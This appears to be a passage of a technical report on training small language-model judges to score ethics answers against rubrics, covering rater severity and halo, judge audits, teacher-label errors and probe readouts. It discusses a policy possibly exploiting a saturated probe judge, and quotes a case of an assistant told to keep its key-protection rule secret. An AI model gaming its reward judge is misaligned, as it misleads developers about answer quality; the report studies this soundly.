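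In *Health Professions Ethics Rubric*, Poirier, Hecht and colleagues (2015) had two pharmacy and two dental teachers score ethics cases from 16 student teams. The table gives the range of correlations between raters.

| Part of the rubric | Correlation between raters |
|---|---|
| Issues | 0.320–0.758 |
| Principles | 0.610–0.838 |
| Options | 0.655–0.843 |
| Analysis | 0.667–0.918 |
| Solution | 0.739–0.886 |
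| Overall score | 0.790–0.906 |

The raters agreed well on overall scores and least well on identifying the issues, which sounds like the easiest part. With only 16 cases, the individual figures are imprecise. For example, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7. Still, if a small judge learns from total scores, its developers may see that it agrees well with human raters and miss that the raters disagreed with each other about parts of the rubric.

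Raters can also agree perfectly while measuring the wrong thing. Barney, Wind and Krishna (2026), in *Using large language models to evaluate ethical persuasion text*, had language models rate speeches and other texts for ethical persuasion. One of their experimental prompts defined the levels by how often a text used words such as "we" and "our", so raters could agree by counting those words, without judging whether the persuasion was ethical.

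### Severity, halo and drift

Disagreements between raters often follow a pattern. A rater's overall impression can influence every score (halo), and some raters consistently score lower or higher than others (severity). Raters' standards can also change over time (drift). People may drift when they get tired, so the two members of each James Madison pair read their essays in opposite orders. A model's standards can change when its provider updates it.

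In the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes illustrates rater severity with a German language test. Two trained raters both read 21 essays and gave the same level to only 24% of them, yet their scores had a correlation of 0.66. They put the essays in a similar order and differed mainly in harshness, with one never giving a higher level than the other. A correlation doesn't measure that difference, because it stays the same when one rater takes a point off every score.

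GRPO also ignores uniform severity. It subtracts the group's average reward, so a judge that lowers every answer's score by the same amount does no damage. But if the judge is so strict about C3 that no answer in a group gets credit for it, C3 has no effect on the comparison, just like a criterion that every answer meets.

### Many-facet Rasch measurement

To separate the quality of an answer from the severity of its rater, educational researchers use many-facet Rasch measurement. For yes-or-no criteria the model is:

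$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta_n-\beta_i-\alpha_j$$

Here *p* is the probability that rater *j* marks criterion *i* as met in answer *n*. It rises with the quality of the answer (θ) and falls with the difficulty of the criterion (β) and the severity of the rater (α). All three are measured in logits. Scales with more than two levels need an extra term for the step from each level to the next. If an answer has a quality of 1 and the criterion a difficulty of 0.5, a rater of average severity (0) marks it as met 62% of the time. A harsh rater with a severity of 1 does so 38% of the time, and a lenient rater with a severity of −1 does so 82% of the time.

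The analysis needs raters to score some of the same essays, because otherwise the analyst can't tell a harsh rater from one who got weak essays. In Eckes's example, two raters read each of 307 essays, and one person also rescored two essays from each of the other 17 raters to link them all. Software then finds the qualities, difficulties and severities that best fit all the scores. The analyst can use these to calculate a fair score, which is the score a rater of average severity would have given the essay.

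The last step is to examine the residuals, the gaps between actual scores and the model's predictions. If one rater's residuals on different criteria rise and fall together, a halo effect is a likely explanation. If a rater keeps scoring below the prediction on one criterion, that rater is especially severe on that criterion.

Even after training, Eckes's raters differed in severity by as much as 4.64 logits, nearly a third of the range between the weakest and strongest examinees. Adjusted for the essays each rater had read, the harshest rater's average score was 3.00 and the most lenient's was 4.23, on a scale from 2 to 5.

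Holzman (2018) applied the method to ethics essays from James Madison University and found that some raters were harsher than others and that their harshness varied between parts of the rubric. The variation between parts is a human version of weighting drift, since a rater who is strict about one part and lenient about another changes how much each contributes to the ranking. Holzman found no relationship between raters' harshness and their knowledge of ethical reasoning.

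Rasch models assume that all criteria measure one underlying quality, which is a strong assumption for moral reasoning. Answers A and B in the nurse example have different strengths but the same total, so the model would give them about the same quality estimate and leave the difference in the residuals. The method is therefore better suited to checking raters than to replacing their separate verdicts with one estimate.

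Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a related model to check language-model judges. They first test whether a judge's scores stay consistent when they add typos, line breaks and synonyms to its instructions. They compare its scores with people's only if it passes. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a mismatch came from inconsistent scoring or from different standards applied consistently.

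### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores among its sources and predicts which extra ratings would improve reliability most. *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit of essay scoring, suits this method because every judge scored every essay three times. Twelve models from four providers graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five competencies worth 200 points each. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays that two trained people had scored. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The smallest model with a published size has 32 billion parameters, so the results apply to small judges only by analogy.

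| Source of variation in the ENEM totals | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
| Severity of the judge | 16.7% |
| Judge's severity on particular topics | 1.0% |
| Judge's disagreement about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Differences between repeated calls | 7.8% |

The reliability coefficient is the variation between essays divided by the sum of that variation and the error terms. For one call to a randomly chosen judge, the shares in the table give 56.7/(56.7 + 16.7 + 1.0 + 14.3 + 7.8), or 0.59. Averaging three calls to the same judge shrinks only the last error term and raises the coefficient to 0.62. Averaging one call to each of three different judges shrinks all four error terms and raises it to 0.81. Averaging across judges wouldn't remove a bias that they share, and 11 of the 12 scored the essays lower than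 the human reference.

### What the audit of 12 judges found

The judges differed widely in severity, even though their correlations with the human scores, the usual measure, were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. The 219-point gap between them, on a 1,000-point scale, is equivalent to more than one scoring step on each of the five competencies.

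The human reference scores came from online correction platforms, not a controlled panel, so the zero point they set for severity is uncertain, but the range across judges doesn't depend on it. On the English essays, the judges' averages differed by 15 to 33% of the scale, while the two trained human raters' averages differed by 1% or less. Rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the judges' ranking from lenient to severe, but rewording the English one changed it considerably.

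Five pairs of models showed what happens when a developer switches to a newer version:

| Change of model | Average gap to human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
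| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 to −40 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and partly reflects severity, changed in four of the five cases. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction that agreement would stay the same while severity moved. One provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 in the middle of the study. If a hosted judge changes version in the middle of a run, a developer could mistake the change for progress by the policy. A small judge running on the developer's own machines avoids this kind of drift.

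Repeated calls made the scores stable but not accurate. Every judge reached a self-consistency of 0.80 within one or two calls. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the gap between the two trained human raters. On one of those sets, the judge's error was 3.54 points and the gap between the raters was 1.88.

### Calibration on anchor answers

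A developer can correct a judge's severity with a small set of anchor essays. People and the judge both score the anchors, and the developer subtracts the average difference from the judge's later scores. In the audit, 10 anchors gave most of the improvement, reducing the typical error on other ENEM essays from 191 points to 167. Using 30 anchors reduced it to 162, and 100 reduced it to 160. Also rescaling the judge's scores reduced the error to 154 with 100 anchors. The remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, which adjustments of this kind can't fix.

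The remaining error can still cause many wrong pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Calibration on 100 anchors cut these wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. The anchors also helped detect drift. Rescoring the same 20 essays under both versions reliably revealed four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays.

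Some criteria need more anchors than others. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small judge with no special training for the task, on three essay collections. With the better of two prompts, Llama's agreement with human scores (weighted kappa) was 0.46 on a collection with one overall score, but only 0.18 and 0.27 on the two with separate scores for traits such as grammar and organization. The collections contain different essays, so the type of scoring may not be the only cause of the difference. For the separate traits, most models agreed better with people when the prompt only named the traits than when it included the full rubric.

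Kucia and colleagues found that the models were often too harsh on grammar and conventions, and that very few human scores were needed to detect this bias. Biases on broader traits, such as content and organization, typically took much larger samples to detect. Ethics criteria about how considerations bear on one another probably resemble these broader traits.

Each dilemma in *MoReBench* has its own criteria, so experts would have to judge a new set of anchor answers for every dilemma. Thirty anchor answers for a dilemma with 23 criteria would require 690 expert verdicts. A developer could instead pool the anchors by dimension, for example by estimating one correction for all criteria under logical process, but this would miss any severity specific to a single criterion.

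### Do judges show more halo than people?

The audit measured halo as the average correlation between a judge's residuals on the five ENEM competencies. This correlation was 0.26 across the 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In the planned comparison, the correlations for trained people scoring two sets of English essays were 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The judges seemed to show at least as much halo as people, though the comparison was between Portuguese competencies and English ones.

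A follow-up test reversed the result. The judges scored the same English traits as the people, and a single model analyzed all the scores together:

| Essay set | Median judge | The two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. The people's scores had not changed, and their halo values rose only because the statistical model now included the judges. Halo figures from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies use the same rubric and analysis. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the follow-up came after the first result was known, and a different result might not have prompted it.

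The remedy for halo worked better. Six of the cheaper judges scored 125 essays again, with a separate call for each competency instead of one call for all five. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. The drop could also come from more random error in the scores, which lowers the correlations between them, so a developer should check that the separate scores match human scores on each competency at least as well as the joint ones did. For an ethics rubric with 23 criteria, this method would require 23 calls per answer.

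## Building the small judge from a larger judge's labels

A small judge makes it affordable to judge each of 23 criteria in a separate call, but it first has to learn to recognize when an answer meets a criterion. Developers usually collect answers of varied quality, have a larger teacher judge mark each answer on every criterion, check a sample of the marks by hand, and train the small model on the marks. They also choose a readout, the method for getting a verdict from the small model. Zhang and colleagues built their ethics judge from GPT-5's marks. Xie and colleagues describe the steps in more detail, but they worked with general and science questions and used GPT-4o as the teacher.

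The answers have to vary because a model that rarely sees an unmet criterion can't learn to recognize one. GPT-5 had often refused or failed to write bad answers on purpose, so Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o. For each general question, it wrote one answer that met all six criteria, one that sounded authoritative but failed most of them, and one meant to meet about half. A weaker model wrote a fourth without seeing the rubric. They kept a question only if GPT-4o scored the first answer 10 out of 10, the second at most 3, and at least one of the others in between. About a third of the questions survived, and the filter probably removed many whose criteria were hard to apply.

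A judge for the nurse's dilemma would learn little from answers that don't address the nurse's question. It needs pairs of answers like A and B, which look about equally competent but fail different criteria.

### The teacher's own errors

The small judge learns the teacher's mistakes along with its correct verdicts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared 18 models with human labels on 2,458 verdicts about research reports and the transcripts of coding agents. The best model on the reports reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and a different model was best on the transcripts, at 89.4%. Accuracy would probably be lower on ethics criteria, because Peng and colleagues excluded criteria that called for subjective preferences or couldn't be settled from the evidence.

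One example, condensed from a real case, concerns a coding assistant with hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. A user asks for a payment key, and the assistant refuses, citing the rule. The criterion asks whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The assistant failed this criterion by citing the rule, but the judge marked it as met because the assistant had protected the key. The judge overlooked the stated requirement and applied a general norm about keeping secrets.

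The same thing could easily happen with moral advice, where a judge model strongly favors certain recommendations. C2 requires the answer to name what the colleague stands to lose. If an answer omits this but urges the nurse to tell the patient everything, a judge that favors honesty might still credit C2.

Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. In "partial satisfaction", the judge treats a criterion as met when the answer contains only part of the required content, which is how Answer B could earn C3. In "requirement expansion", the judge adds a condition that the criterion doesn't contain. It might, for example, deny C4 to an answer that compares two options but recommends neither.

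Three leading models made mostly different mistakes as judges, with an average overlap of 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the transcripts, so a second teacher could expose many of the first one's errors. Their strictness also depended on the task. GPT-5.4 tended to add requirements when judging transcripts but to accept near misses when judging reports. A developer therefore can't measure how strict a teacher is on one kind of material and assume it will be equally strict on moral dilemmas.

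GPT-4o, the teacher Xie and colleagues used, did poorly on the difficult criteria in *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of verdicts on whether answers followed instructions. Its balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy items and 56.0% on the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. The hard items are those on which four judges still disagreed after a second look, so 56% is not GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary criteria. The benchmark's labels also came from two reasoning models that agreed with each other, and people agreed with those labels 85% of the time in a sample of 160 items from the whole benchmark. Criteria without clear-cut standards, such as whether an answer completes the task, were among those that were difficult for most judges.

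How a developer queries the teacher also affects the labels. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 give reasons and judge one criterion per call, its balanced accuracy was 82.2%, but this fell to 70.4% with the whole checklist in one call. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole rubric at once and asked for a short justification before each verdict. Their small judge learned to give separate verdicts from labels that GPT-4o had produced together, so it could have inherited any halo effect in them. It is uncertain how much this matters for ethics answers, because in Peng and colleagues' tests, grouping criteria made judging much worse on the long coding transcripts but had small and mixed effects on the reports.

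### Checking the labels

On Xie and colleagues' general questions, humans and GPT-4o agreed on 90.9% of single-criterion verdicts by weight, and agreed least on soft criteria. Agreement rose to 96% when the researchers totaled the human and GPT-4o verdicts separately and compared which of two answers each scored higher. Errors on single criteria often don't change which answer wins, so a developer who checks only overall preferences will overestimate the quality of the labels.

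GPT-5 marked 99 of the science answers again and agreed with GPT-4o on 85.3% of the criteria. Nobody audited the science labels criterion by criterion, and the two models could share errors, so this agreement doesn't establish that 85% of the labels are right. It does show that about a seventh of them depend on the choice of teacher.

In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) filtered the teacher's labels automatically. The teacher, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, marked the criteria for pairs of answers from a dataset that records which answer in each pair is better. They kept the teacher's marks only when these favored the better answer, then used them to train an 8-billion-parameter judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 86.3% before training to 93.2% after. It isn't clear what counts as accurate, because the original dataset contains overall preferences but no verdicts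 on single criteria.

The filter has a further drawback for ethics, because it keeps errors that come from a correct overall impression. Suppose that experts prefer Answer A to Answer B overall, and that the teacher correctly denies A the points for C4 and C5 but wrongly credits B with C3. B then wins by 14 points to 11, and the filter rightly discards the marks. But if the teacher marks B correctly and its favorable overall impression of A leads it to credit A with C4 and C5, A wins by 14 to 11. The filter then keeps two false labels, and the small judge learns from them. Yu and colleagues also trained their judge to mark all criteria in one pass, so the small judge's own overall impression can also affect its marks on individual criteria.

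### Three readouts and fine-tuning

Once the labels are ready, the developer can get a verdict from the same small model in three ways. In the simplest, the model reads the question, the answer and one criterion, then writes its verdict as text. A program converts this to 1 or 0 and treats any verdict it can't interpret as invalid.

The second readout uses the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. For criterion *j*, the developer takes the difference between their logarithms and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ:

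$$\Delta_j=\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No}),\qquad p_j=\sigma(\Delta_j)=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

The third is a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. As the model processes text, each layer represents every token by a long list of numbers. The probe takes the list *h* for the last token of the prompt and calculates:

$$p_j=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}h_j+b)$$

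Training adjusts only the weights **w** and the constant *b*, not the language model, so that *p* is high when the teacher marked the criterion as met and low when it didn't. The developer uses separate questions to choose which layer to read and where to put the cutoff between met and unmet.

For the reward, the second and third readouts can replace the yes-or-no verdict with the probability:

$$R=\frac{\sum_j |w_j|\,p_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

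Here *w* with a subscript is the rubric's weight for a criterion, and *p* is the probability that the answer meets the criterion, which for a negative criterion means avoiding the error. Suppose the model reads Answer B with criterion C3 and assigns a probability of 0.30 to "Yes" and 0.20 to "No". If it writes "Yes", B gets all 3 points for C3. The second readout gives a probability of 0.6, so B gets 1.8 points. A probe that distinguishes naming two interests from connecting them might give a probability of 0.2, so B would get 0.6 points. Probabilities let the reward reflect the judge's uncertainty, but an answer can then get points for a criterion it doesn't meet.

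One can also fine-tune the language model itself to produce the teacher's verdicts, usually by training a small set of added weights. One can then use any of the three readouts on the fine-tuned model.

### How well the readouts matched the teacher

Xie and colleagues compared the readouts on Qwen3 models of four sizes. The table gives the readouts' macro-F1 against GPT-4o's labels on 300 held-out science questions.

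| Model size | Generated verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smallest model with a probe beat the largest model without one. Most errors in the 1.7-billion-parameter model's generated verdicts were false credits. In one case, the question asked for the main process that releases energy in stars, and the answer named the fusion of hydrogen into helium. A criterion also required an explanation that fusion converts mass into energy, which the answer lacked. The probe didn't credit it, but the generated verdict did, which is the same error as crediting Answer B with C3. The probe also made mistakes, such as failing to credit a wavefunction that an answer had stated explicitly.

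The comparison somewhat favors the probe. The probe was trained on labels for 1,000 questions and had a tuned cutoff, while the other two readouts had no training on the labels. The prompt for generated verdicts also told the model not to explain itself, and Pan and colleagues found that giving reasons first raised judges' accuracy by 7 to 8 points. Fine-tuning on the same labels makes the comparison fairer. It raised the score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's generated verdicts from 0.443 to 0.708 and lowered the probe's score slightly, to 0.828. On the general questions, where every rubric had the same six-part format, the fine-tuned model's generated verdicts had a weighted accuracy of 0.902, compared with 0.875 for the probe.

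The 8-billion-parameter probe's score of 0.864 is slightly above the 0.853 macro-F1 between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The gap is small, and the two figures come from different samples. But if a small judge agrees with its teacher more closely than another strong model does, it may be learning the teacher's labeling tendencies along with the rubric.

Probes need few labels. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe reached 0.805 with the answers to only 100 questions. Xie and colleagues paid GPT-4o about $2.43 to label 500 answers for the version they later used as a reward. Labeling 500 answers against an ethics rubric would cost more, around $250, if GPT-5 judged 23 criteria per answer at about two cents a verdict. That is a quarter of what a single training step would cost with GPT-5 as the judge.

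The probe agreed with GPT-4o less often when the answers came from other models. The original test used the dataset's reference answers and answers written by Qwen3-4B. When Xie and colleagues added answers from Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, the probe's macro-F1 dropped from 0.835 to 0.741. Half of the enlarged test consists of the original answers, so the combined score understates the drop on the new ones. The probe agreed with GPT-4o on 84.3% of verdicts about the original answers and 74.6% of all verdicts. Both halves have the same number of criteria per answer, so it must have agreed on only about 65% of verdicts about the new answers.

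That matters for training because the policy's answers change as it learns, so a judge that starts out accurate can become less accurate as those answers move away from the labelled examples. Performance also dropped when the subject changed. A probe trained on science reached 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine. Xie and colleagues didn't test ethics.

### What happened when the probes gave the rewards

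They then used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO on 1,600 science questions. The policy wrote four answers to each question. After 800 steps, GPT-4o scored the trained policies on 100 other questions.

| Judge giving the rewards | Policy's final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6-billion probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
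| 1.7-billion probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4-billion probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8-billion probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8-billion generated verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Every judge produced a large improvement over the untrained policy, but their ranking is less certain. The intervals for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and the 8-billion-parameter generated verdicts overlap widely. These intervals reflect only the choice of test questions. Xie and colleagues report one training run per judge, so a different random start might have changed the order.

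The 8-billion-parameter probe agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed answers but trained the worst policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the probe saturated, giving nearly every answer the top reward. At step 800, they examined eight groups of four answers for each of three judges. The 8-billion-parameter probe's rewards averaged 1.000, with a typical spread of 0.0005 within a group, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and 0.102 for the generated verdicts.

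GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so saturation doesn't shrink its advantages. Rewards of 0.9990, 0.9995, 0.9995 and 1.0000 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, with +1.41 for the best answer and −1.41 for the worst. But a reward difference of 0.001 is probably a poor measure of which answer is better, so the policy may have been learning from noise.

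The evidence for this account is thin because it comes from only 32 answers per judge at the end of training, when saturation could be a result of the training rather than the cause of its failure. The policy may have found a style that the probe always accepts. One of its answers contained repeated fragments of chat formatting and scored zero with GPT-4o. The probe may also have been overconfident. Each layer of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model represents a token with 4,096 numbers, and the probe was trained on roughly 3,400 labels. With more adjustable weights than labels, a linear classifier can usually fit every label exactly, which tends to push its probabilities toward 0 and 1. Checking the spread of rewards on the policy's own answers early in training would help separate these explanations.

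A more basic limitation is that GPT-4o both supplied the labels for the probes and scored the final policies, so a policy that learned to suit GPT-4o's quirks would have scored higher in the test. The generated verdicts came from a model with no training on GPT-4o's labels, which put them at a disadvantage. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, a member of the research team did confirm the broad improvement, preferring the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe in 72 cases and the untrained policy in 6. That comparison doesn't show whether the probe was a better judge than the generated verdicts, or which criteria improved.

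### Reducing a rubric to five scores

Xie and colleagues' probe still has to run the language model once per criterion. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, reduced this to one run per answer by leaving the rubric out of the judge's input. They used a language model to draw 25 general criteria from 70 pairs of answers, and grouped them under accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. Two teacher models scored answers from 1 to 5 on each dimension, and five linear probes learned to predict the average of the teachers' scores. The reward is the mean of the five probes' outputs:

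$$R=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}s_k$$

The method is fast and ranks answers well. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 68.1% across four preference benchmarks. Among existing judges with 4 to 8 billion parameters for which Wang and colleagues had results on all four, the best averaged 64.7%. But a single probe trained to predict the average of the five dimension scores reached 67.0%, so most of the ranking performance doesn't depend on keeping the dimensions separate.

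Wang and colleagues tested whether the five scores measure different things by damaging each of 200 good answers along one dimension at a time. In every case, the damaged dimension's score fell the most, which suggests the scores are at least partly distinct. But the accuracy score fell by 0.63 points when they damaged clarity and by only 0.15 when they damaged accuracy. Garbling an answer can also make it less accurate, and the clarity edits may have been more severe. Still, a developer who saw a low accuracy score couldn't assume that the answer contained a factual error.

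Much of the nurse rubric would disappear under this scheme. C1, C2 and C4 would become part of coverage. One of the 25 criteria checks whether an answer's parts form a consistent whole, which is a much weaker requirement than C3. Clarity would determine a fifth of the reward, whereas C5 is worth only 1 point in 14. The scheme also has no separate penalty for advising deception. And because the rubric isn't part of the judge's input, if an expert added a criterion about future patients, the reward wouldn't change unless the developer retrained the judge.

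Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria don't adapt to each question. That may be a reasonable trade-off for speed when ranking everyday answers. But an expert ethics rubric is valuable mainly for its details about the case, which the five scores leave out.

### When a judge becomes a classifier for one task

Earlier work had shown that a trained judge's verdicts can stop depending on what it is supposed to assess. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four fine-tuned judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each did about as well as GPT-4 on test data that resembled its own training data, but often much worse on other tasks. One of them, Prometheus, was trained to grade single answers and beat GPT-4 at that. On another judge's test set, where it had to choose between two answers, it was right 24.6% of the time, or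 54.2% if it graded each answer separately. GPT-4 was right 84.2% of the time.

The judges also barely responded to instructions about what to look for. For example, Auto-J's accuracy at detecting factual errors was 58.3% when its prompt asked about factual errors and 59.6% with its ordinary prompt. On tests where the wrong answer was more polished, all four judges did worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned general language models into classifiers for one task. A much smaller classifier that can't write text gave similar verdicts to a fine-tuned language model when trained on the same data.

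These were 2023 models with fixed evaluation formats, so the results don't show that every small judge today has the same weakness. Xie and colleagues' probe is given a different criterion each time and partly generalizes from science to medicine, which a classifier for one narrow task would be unlikely to do. But a judge that ignores its instructions would be useless for a rubric, because it would give C3 the same verdict whether the criterion required an explanation of how the interests conflict or just a mention of both.

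A specialized classifier can outperform a general model when the criteria never change. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines 1,240 student answers to four chemistry questions, which people had graded on 27 fixed criteria. A small classifier from earlier work, trained on those grades, agreed with 86.8% of them. Gemini-3-Flash, a much larger model with no such training, agreed with 78.0%, or 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. The classifier had hundreds of student answers to learn from for each criterion. Each MoReBench dilemma has its own criteria, so a judge has to interpret mostly criteria it has not seen before. A developer could collect enough answers to train a specialized judge for a few dilemmas, but could then train the policy on only those few.

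### Does a detailed rubric make a cheap judge good enough?

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, makes the strongest case for cheap judges. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for 0.2%. Replacing the two most expensive judges with the two cheapest changed an answer's score by an average of 1.9% of full marks. More powerful models, added as a check, gave much the same scores.

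Lin notes that the study's cheap judges are small only compared with the leading models from the same companies, so they are not small judges in this report's sense. The study also sets no lower limit on how capable a judge has to be. Since no person graded the answers, the judges could also agree on wrong grades. They did pass a basic test, giving blank answers zero every time and official answers nearly full marks.

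In Lin's study, the word "rubric" covers both the official answer and the grading criteria. To find out which part mattered, Lin had the judges regrade 12 of the questions with less guidance. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference (the intraclass correlation between judges went from 0.880 to 0.888). When Lin removed the official answer too, the correlation fell to 0.628, scores rose by 0.074 of full marks, and judges that reasoned more stayed closer to the original grades. The judges could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves.

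Moral dilemmas have criteria but no official answer. Only three of the 12 questions in Lin's experiment combined detailed criteria with no official answer, and all three were essays. Whatever guidance the judges had, their scores for the six writers' essays differed by at most 0.04 of full marks. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. In the second case, judges of ethical reasoning could have the same problem, and their scores would then give GRPO little training signal.

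Part of Lin's result should still apply, because some criteria nearly contain their own answer. C1 names the patient's interest in knowing, so a small judge only has to find it in the text. For C3, the judge has to work out whether a passage really connects the two interests, without being told what a correct explanation looks like. That is closer to solving the dilemma than to checking an answer against a key. GPT-5-nano's drop with minimal reasoning on MoReBench, whose criteria come without official answers, fits Lin's finding that reasoning matters when the judge has no official answer.

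Tests of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters also suggest that a written criterion isn't always enough. On Peng and colleagues' research reports, Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 91.4%. On the coding transcripts, where the evidence for a verdict is scattered over a long text, Qwen3.5-9B scored 71.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%. The older Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing on the reports. None of these models was trained specifically as a judge, and such training might close some of the gap.

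Developers could try to make up for the lack of an official answer by adding graded examples to the judge's prompt. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry test, adding five examples corrected 54 of 819 verdicts but made 32 others wrong, so the benefit was modest even with clear criteria. For C3, a developer could reuse the answers used to test its wording, marking strong arguments for opposite conclusions as met and a tidy list like Answer B as unmet.

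## Testing whether the criteria are still judged separately

A small judge can return a verdict on every criterion and still base them all on one impression of the answer. In the nurse example, suppose Answer B's clarity leads the judge to credit it with C3, although B never explains how the patient's interest and the colleague's stake bear on each other. B then scores 14/14, or 1.00, and Answer A stays at 11/14, or 0.79. If the other two answers in the group still earn 7 and 3 points, B's advantage rises from +0.90 to +1.27 and A's falls to +0.54, so training reinforces B's way of writing more than twice as strongly as A's. Yet the judge got 11 of the 12 verdicts on A and B right, so it would do very well in an agreement test.

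### How separate verdicts merge

Developers often put the whole rubric in one prompt to save calls, and the verdict on one criterion can then depend on which others are listed. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this with medical conversations from HealthBench. Four open-weight models judged up to ten criteria per conversation, first in separate calls and then all in one call.

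| Judge | Verdicts that stayed the same | Conversations in which every verdict stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 36% |

The test set had only about 50 conversations, so the gap between the two largest models is weak evidence of a real difference. Random variation explains few of the changes, because each model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when it repeated an evaluation. Reordering the criteria changed some verdicts. These results show that the verdicts depend on each other, but not that an overall impression is the cause, because a verdict can also change when the model loses track of a long list.

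Training can merge the criteria too. Suppose the small judge is trained only to reproduce the teacher's total score. A and B both have 11 points, so the judge could give A B's verdicts. It would be wrong about C3, C4 and C5, but its training error would be zero. Zhang and colleagues avoided the extreme form of this problem by training their ethics judge on the separate verdicts as well as the total.

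Labeling each criterion separately does less to teach a judge to distinguish them if good answers in the training data tend to meet every criterion. Suppose 80% of the answers meet either all of the criteria or none, and the rest meet half. A judge that has learned only to tell good answers from bad ones would get every label right in the first group and about half in the second, or about 90% overall. This is higher than the 87% agreement Zhang and colleagues reported on real-world dilemmas, so their figure doesn't rule out such a judge.

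### How little an overall comparison reveals about one criterion

Many judges learn from overall preferences between two answers. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) calculated how much such a preference reveals about a single criterion, and called the lost information "criterion dilution".

Let Δ be the amount by which the first answer is better than the second on C3. A judge that considers only C3 prefers the first answer with probability *p*₁. A judge that compares the answers overall gives C3 a share α of its attention, and the differences on all other criteria add up to *Z*. It prefers the first answer with probability *p*₂:

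$$p_1=\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad p_2=\sigma\big(\beta(\alpha\Delta+Z)\big)$$

As before, σ is the logistic function, and β is how sharply the judge reacts to a difference in quality. Fisher information measures how precisely one verdict lets an observer estimate Δ. It is high when a small change in Δ makes a large difference to the probability:

$$I=\frac{(dp/d\Delta)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

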